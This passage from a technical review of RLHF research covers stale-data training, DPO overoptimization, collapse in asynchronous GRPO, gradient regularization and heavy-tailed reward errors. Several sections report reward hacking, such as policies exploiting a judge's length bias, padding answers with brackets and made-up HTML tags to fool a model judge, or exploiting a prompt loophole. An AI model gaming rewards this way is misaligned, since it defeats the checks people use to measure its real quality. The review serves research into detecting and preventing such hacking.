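PPO did best with fresh data, but Online DPO was the most robust to stale data. At N = 4, Online DPO reached a higher win rate at lower perplexity than PPO or RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. At N = 64, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. To test whether this was simply because Online DPO sees two answers per prompt, the team drew two answers and trained the model to imitate the better one, but this method did not hold up under stale data. They suggest that Online DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a good answer with a bad one. The result fits that explanation, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The finding that Online DPO drifts less also depends on using perplexity to measure drift.

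### Overoptimization without a reward model

Ordinary DPO is an extreme case of training on stale data, because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons and never samples from the policy. Although DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found the same rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues had seen.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. With weak penalties, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

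DPO trains no separate reward model, but its policy can still overoptimize because the comparisons constrain only the answers in the dataset. During training, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers often both fall, so the lost probability must go to answers that no labeller compared. Rafailov and colleagues found that some of this fall accompanies improvement, but quality drops beyond a certain point.

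DPO's implicit score also predicts preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model. Huang and colleagues found this on held-out pairs at all three model sizes after training both on the same comparisons in the same order. Online DPO avoids part of this problem by comparing the policy's current answers, but it is subject to the errors of the reward model that ranks them.

### Model size and the cost of shortcuts

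In the 2024 reproduction, the policy and the reward model had increased in size together. *Asynchronous RLHF* varied their sizes separately with Online DPO, using 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

A larger reward model let the policy reach the same gold win rate at lower perplexity, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxy reward models can be optimized further. It did not make training more robust to stale data, and the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate at N = 64. A larger policy did help with stale data. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the run with N = 64 finished close to the best one.

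The team also tried two ways of using idle hardware. One, used when generation was the bottleneck, was to make two or three updates on each batch instead of one. At the two smaller model sizes, this raised the win rate for the same number of generated summaries, but at every size the policy drifted more to reach a given win rate.

When training was the bottleneck, they generated four answers per prompt and trained on only the best and the worst. This roughly doubled the reward gap between the two answers, which is close to what you would expect by chance, because the range of four draws from a bell curve averages 2.06 standard deviations, against 1.13 for two. Training needed half as many steps to reach the same win rate and ran 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous version. The policy again drifted further. The extra drift shrank as model size increased but was still visible at 2.8 billion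 parameters.

Both shortcuts made the curve itself worse, which stale data under PPO had not done. Comparing only speed and win rate would not have shown this. The summarization experiments did not test the policies on unrelated tasks, so they do not show whether the extra drift did any harm.

### The chatbot and its judge

For a larger test, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 on No Robots, a set of 10,000 human-written demonstrations. GPT-4o compared four answers to each prompt, three from the model and one written by a human, and the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons. GPT-4o then judged the finished chatbots against human-written answers to new prompts.

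| Model | Win rate against human answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.8% | 198 |
| Online DPO, synchronous | 57.2% | 286 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2% | 291 |
| PPO, synchronous | 53.0% | 220 |
| PPO, asynchronous | 52.6% | 229 |

The human answers averaged 180 tokens. The table supports the paper's main claim that learning from answers one step old does no visible harm. The two Online DPO chatbots' answers are almost the same length, so a judge that favours long answers would favour both about equally.

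The rise from 31.8% to 57.2% is harder to interpret because GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the results. Its judgments can expose errors that the reward model made in imitating GPT-4o. But if GPT-4o itself overrates long answers, the reward model can learn that bias, the policy can exploit it, and GPT-4o will score the result as an improvement. The paper does not repeat the 2024 comparison of answers at similar lengths, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain reflects better quality.

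PPO's reward-model score was similar to Online DPO's, and its answers were about a quarter shorter, but GPT-4o rated them lower. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute this to PPO's instability and the difficulty of tuning it. PPO may also have exploited the reward model more, or GPT-4o may have preferred the longer answers. Human ratings of length-matched answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

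A test on school mathematics doesn't need a judge, because the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Asynchronous Online DPO solved 52.6% of new problems and the synchronous version solved 52.2%, with almost identical perplexity.

### Collapse under stale data

Later methods have improved on these results. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports better speed and performance than Online DPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. But research in 2026 has shown that stale data can do more harm to a policy than slowing its training.

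Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied GRPO, a widely used method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. They trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, replacing the answer-generating policy with the latest version every S updates (S is the same as N above). In the main runs, training was stable when S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

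Among the runs that collapsed, the time until collapse depended only on the learning rate. They collapsed after 32 updates at 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, whatever the value of S. Some of them improved first, so a long rise in reward does not prove that a setting is safe.

This qualifies the earlier finding about N, which came from short runs at essentially one learning rate. But the threshold does not carry over to the summarization runs. In the stalest of those, the product of N and the initial learning rate was about 60 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed, and Online DPO still learned.

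*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; Luke Huang, not the Shengyi Huang of the earlier papers) traces collapse to importance weights. To correct for staleness, a trainer weights each answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio multiplies over every token, so small differences can become enormous in a long answer. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how many answers effectively contribute to the update. Four answers with equal weights count as four, but weights of 8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as only 1.08, so a single answer largely determines the update. In the paper's runs, the effective sample size fell first. The KL between the current policy and the one generating the answers then shot up, and reward and accuracy dropped together.

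Collapse is therefore a different failure from overoptimization: it shows up in the training reward itself, without the need for an outside judge.

*Stable Asynchrony* reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and subtracts a baseline chosen to minimize the noise. With both changes, training stayed stable on answers up to 128 updates old. *Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026), on which Noukhovitch is fourth of six authors, separates the staleness already present when training on a batch begins from the staleness that each further update adds. It handles the first by re-estimating how good each action is under the current policy, and the second by dropping samples whose updates would push the policy too far from the one that generated the data. It reports greater robustness than PPO on simulated robots and than GRPO on mathematics.

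*Stable Asynchrony* also tested the standard remedy for drift, a KL penalty towards a reference model. With answers up to 12 updates old, the penalty did not prevent collapse, and it lowered the best accuracy the policy reached. A stronger penalty might have done better, since the coefficient was only 0.001, a fiftieth of the one in the summarization experiments. But the penalty limits how far the policy moves from a fixed model, whereas the collapse came from the policy's distance to a version of itself a few updates old.

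## Late 2025 to 2026: from limiting drift to keeping the reward accurate

By 2025, developers of reasoning models were abandoning the KL penalty. They mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer, so the policy has no learned reward model to exploit. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert explains that many developers dropped the penalty to help the policy learn.

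### Olmo 3 and checkable rewards

The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, which it released in November 2025, without the penalty. Noukhovitch worked on the model as an intern and led its RL-Zero part, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first teaching it to imitate worked solutions. RL-Zero tests how much reasoning ability this training can add by itself.

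The answer means little if the model has already seen the test problems. Many earlier studies used models such as Qwen 2.5, whose developers keep the pretraining data private. Some of those models improved even when the rewards were random, which raised the suspicion that training only brought out memorized material. Olmo's training data is public, so its developers could screen it for test problems and outsiders can check the result.

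Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, but they can still be overoptimized. In a small controlled experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that a flawed checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during training, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This is an extreme case, because most of the accepted answers were wrong from the start.

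### Steering towards accurate rewards

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to reduce reward hacking by steering the policy towards answers that the proxy reward scores accurately, while letting it move freely from its starting point.

Ideally, they would subtract the reward model's error on the policy's current answers from the reward. They define this error as the Bradley–Terry loss, the average of −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. But computing it during training would require a steady supply of new human comparisons. They therefore penalize the size of the training gradient instead:

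maximize J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

Here φ denotes the policy's weights, J is the policy's average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called gradient regularization, and the argument for it has three steps.

A small gradient means that a small change in the weights hardly changes the reward, so the penalty favours broad plateaus over sharp peaks. (The gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak, but noisy training rarely leaves the policy exactly there, and just beside a sharp peak the gradient is large.)

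On a plateau, small changes to the policy's weights produce slightly different answers with nearly the same reward, so two similar answers are unlikely to receive very different scores.

Finally, if true quality varies smoothly, similar answers deserve similar scores, so a large gap between them must be the proxy's mistake. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers. Call a pair of answers sharp if they lie within a distance δ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. If a random pair from the policy is sharp with probability P, then

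excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

The excess loss is the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss minus the loss of the true reward. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, people would prefer the better answer in a sharp pair at most 62% of the time, but the proxy gives one of the two answers at least an 88% chance of being preferred. The excess loss is then at least 2 × 0.258² × 0.1, or about 0.013. This lower bound is small, since random guessing has a loss of 0.69 per comparison. The bound never exceeds half of P, however large K becomes.

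The inequality also does not guarantee that a reward model without sharp pairs is accurate, only that one with them has some error. For example, a reward model that adds a little for every extra sentence could be smooth and still wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not exclude flat but incorrect maxima. They warn that gradient regularization could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has such maxima, though they did not see this happen.

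They admit two further gaps. The proof assumes that the policy draws continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, whereas a language model picks discrete tokens. The proof also needs a measure of distance under which true quality changes smoothly, but in mathematics changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The theory therefore motivates the method, but the case for using the method depends on the experiments.

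### Moving the anchor forward

The first experiments use reference resets, an existing technique that the paper credits to *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). Training keeps the KL penalty, but every few hundred updates the current policy becomes the new reference model. The reference model therefore catches up with the policy, much as the moving average did in 2022, but in jumps. Elastic Reset instead pulls the policy back and has no KL penalty.

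Ackermann and colleagues argue that these resets implicitly regularize the gradient. The reward soon levels off within each round, and further training then tends to move the policy into flatter regions. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient norm jumped after each reset, then fell along with the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss. Because all three followed the same cycle, this run alone cannot show that flatness made the reward model more accurate.

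The results on the Reddit summaries are strong. The table gives gold win rates, this time from an 8-billion-parameter gold model:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with fixed reference | GRPO with reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

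Resetting the reference policy led to a much higher gold reward than using a constant, weaker KL penalty, although in theory the two should produce the same policy. Applying Korbak and colleagues' formula k times in a row gives a best policy proportional to π₀ · exp(kr/β), which is also the best policy for a fixed reference and a penalty of β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore match one long run at β = 0.06. When the team compared these settings, the proxy rewards were indeed similar at the corresponding point, but the gold rewards were not. Gradually weakening the penalty helped, though not as much as resets.

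This is good evidence that how training proceeds matters as well as where it ends up, but it does not prove that flatness is the reason. The paper offers another explanation for why gradually reducing the penalty worked less well: a moving reference keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, which would help whether or not that region was flat.

### Penalizing the gradient directly

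Reference resets need many extra updates, so the team also penalized the gradient explicitly. Computing the exact gradient of ‖∇J‖² would require second derivatives. They approximate it with two ordinary gradients:

1. The policy generates answers, and the trainer computes the usual loss gradient g, where the loss falls as the reward rises.
2. The trainer temporarily shifts the weights by εg, which makes the reward slightly worse, and computes a second gradient g′ on the same answers.
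3. It restores the original weights and updates them with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε.

The difference between g′ and g shows how fast the gradient changes nearby. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g′ alone. The policy then learns from the gradient at slightly worse weights, which is close to an older method called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). For the 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot, γ was 0.03, and the formula multiplied the correction g′ − g by 30.

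The second gradient adds little time because generating answers takes up most of each step. In one mathematics setup, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the second gradient raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, making the whole step about 1% longer. Strictly, the shifted policy should generate its own answers for g′. When the team tried this, it nearly doubled the running time and gave a worse policy at most penalty strengths, but they ran each setting only once.

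### Results with three kinds of reward

In the chatbot experiments on the AlpacaFarm instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the training comparisons and judged the finished models against reference answers. The other experiments use GSM8K, with either a rule-based check or a small language model as judge. The figures are win rates for AlpacaFarm and true accuracy for GSM8K:

| Task and Qwen 2.5 model | Before | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
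|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization leads in every row. On AlpacaFarm every method could stop early, at its best training win rate, so gradient regularization's advantage there does not come from an arbitrary end point. But the margin is uncertain, because when the team repeated the whole pipeline three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the results for a single method varied by 12 points or more. I calculated simple averages of 32.6% for gradient regularization, 30.6% for reference resets and 30.4% for the KL penalty. Gradient regularization did best with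 the two weaker reward models, and reference resets did best with the strongest.

The main comparison in the summaries omits explicit gradient regularization. In a separate test with Pythia 1B, that method's best result was 58.4%, below the tuned KL penalty and well below reference resets, although the runs may not have been equally long.

On GSM8K with a rule-based reward, a correct answer earned up to 2 points and correct formatting up to 3, which partly explains why the policy concentrated on formatting when trained without regularization. Gradient regularization led to slightly worse formatting but more correct answers. The KL penalty is a weak baseline here, because the team took its strength of 0.05 from the chatbot experiments without tuning it for mathematics.

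Ackermann and colleagues also report that gradient regularization stops the policy from neglecting hard questions. Accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 46.3% to 57.6% with regularization and to 54.8% without it. After step 250, the unregularized policy kept improving only on the easiest fifth of questions. But it lost the most accuracy, 2.3 points, on the second-easiest group and only 0.9 points on the hardest. This looks more like a general decline than neglect of hard questions.

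The experiment with a language model as judge shows the clearest reward hacking. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the correct solution. Without regularization, the policy learned to add excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose while true accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so it might serve as a warning sign. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) also looks for reward hacking in gradients.

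Unlike the 2023 paper, which used HumanEval, none of these experiments measures forgetting on unrelated tasks. This matters because gradient regularization removes the one term that held the policy near its starting model. Lambert cites a potentially helpful result from Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original policy, measured on the new task (R² = 0.96). They also found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original policy even without a penalty.

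### When the errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue that a KL penalty can fail for a different reason, which is that the reward model makes enormous errors too often. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero, and its answers may be no better than the starting model's.

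A policy can raise its average reward while keeping the KL small by very rarely giving an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. Suppose the reward is heavy-tailed, and the starting model produces a reward above t with probability 1/t². A new policy produces such rewards with probability 10/t, which adds at least 10 to the average. With t = one million, it does so once in 100,000 answers, and the KL is only about 0.00015. If the starting probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, the KL for the same change would be about 10. Korbak and colleagues' formula also fails in the heavy-tailed case, because the sum that should normalize the probabilities is infinite for every β.

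If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues concede that the error is probably not independent of quality in practice.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot were roughly normally distributed, and so were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for overrated text also found nothing worth exploiting, since a policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would need a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed rarer errors.

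Heavy-tailed reward errors and sharp reward maxima are separate problems. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 cannot make an enormous error, yet the policy still hacked it. Conversely, a reward model could hugely overrate a broad family of similar answers, and gradient regularization would not help because the maximum is not sharp. Capping the reward addresses heavy tails but does not remove a sharp peak below the cap.

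### Later tests

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested gradient regularization independently. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured true reward with the loophole removed:

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
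|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Deng and colleagues' method (rank 5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Gradient regularization delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A loophole that works for every problem may be the kind of flat, wrong maximum that Ackermann and colleagues warned about, although Deng and colleagues did not measure its flatness. Deng and colleagues' method needs clean data, because it allows updates only in directions learned from a short period of supervised training on such data. They describe the study as preliminary, and a differently tuned penalty might have delayed the collapse longer.

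Flatness may also limit the loss of variety. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) added periodic SAM steps to GRPO. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model could solve 64.0% of the test problems when given repeated attempts. After ordinary GRPO training, it could no longer solve 6.3% of the test problems, compared with 2.8% after GRPO with the SAM steps.

With the SAM steps, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, though the confidence intervals overlap. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. These results measure forgetting within mathematics, not the alignment tax on other tasks.

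Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show how a KL penalty can preserve errors that training would otherwise remove. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. In the base model, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted error, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because the checker rejected that answer on the other problems and the model used the same weights for all of them. A KL penalty of 0.3 brought the share back to the base model's level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

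When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, training no longer reliably suppressed it, and at a higher learning rate training strongly amplified the error. Li and colleagues therefore recommend first fixing the errors that a model repeats across problems. They say Ackermann and colleagues' conclusion about the KL penalty is compatible with theirs, but they did not test gradient regularization.

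### Back to the sampling policy

Developers have meanwhile returned to regularization, this time to stabilize training. Lambert reports that models that use tools over many turns become unstable when the policy in training drifts from the one that generated the answers. Asynchronous training and small numerical differences between the generation and training software contribute to this drift. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, instability was absent below five turns and increased beyond 10. A small KL penalty towards the reference model made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe leaves it out.

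GLM-5 also omits the penalty. Sources disagree about Kimi K2. Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that kept the penalty, but Lambert writes that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have none.

The newer methods compare the policy with the version that sampled the data. PPO does this through the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which can be misleading for rare tokens. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 10, although less than a thousandth of the total probability has moved. A rise from 0.50 to 0.58 moves almost 90 times as much probability but gives a ratio of only 1.16. A method called DPPO therefore measures the change in probability and excludes tokens for which it is too large.

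Like the moving average of 2022, this kind of constraint limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total. It keeps the sampled answers relevant to the policy that learns from them, but it does not measure whether the reward for those answers is accurate.
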